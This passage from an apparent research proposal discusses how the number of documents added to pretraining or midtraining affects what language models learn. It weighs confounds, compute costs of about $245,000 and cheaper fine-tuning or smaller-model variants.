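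The dose might also matter only because it changes how often a model shows the behaviour before post-training. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) gives a reason to check this. The experimenters showed the open model Ministral 3 8B zero, one, two or four examples of a physical mechanism and then used reinforcement learning. The model learned the mechanism in 15 of 18 cases with at least one example, compared with two of six without any. Across this model and another, training succeeded in all 22 cases where the model had seen examples and already succeeded in at least 2% of attempts. In the graded-dose experiment, it would be worth measuring, before each model sees any dilemmas, how often it leaves the last step to the user, and then checking whether the dose still predicts the result after accounting for that rate.

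### Cost and smaller versions

Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours to train on H100 processors. Training seven such models would cost about $245,000, or $490,000 if each were trained twice to see how much results vary between runs. Filtering the corpus and searching for short programs would add to the cost. The total would be easily within a large developer's budget but beyond that of most university groups.

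A version that needs less compute would start from an existing base model and add the documents in midtraining. Researchers couldn't then control the rest of the corpus, so even the model with no added documents would have been trained on the advice about jigsaws. This version also wouldn't test whether the same documents have a different effect earlier in training, as Tice and colleagues' results suggest they might.

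The easiest useful step would be to repeat the Acaciawl experiment with 0, 10, 1,000 and 100,000 documents, and record the model's loss on each answer about owls before it trains on that answer. This needs only fine-tuning, and would show whether training on documents about a character changes the shape of the learning curve. However, it would test a stated preference for a tree, which is very different from a value that a model acts on.

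Training much smaller models from scratch would also save money, but a negative result would be hard to interpret, because 1,000 documents that had no effect on a small model might still be enough for a large one. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that, among toy language models, larger ones needed a smaller dose of early exposure to reach 90% of a reference model's accuracy. In the dispatcher experiments, midtraining on up to 50 million tokens had no effect on the behaviour of a four-billion-parameter model, although larger models did respond. Running the experiment at two or three sizes would at least show whether the required dose rises or falls with model size.
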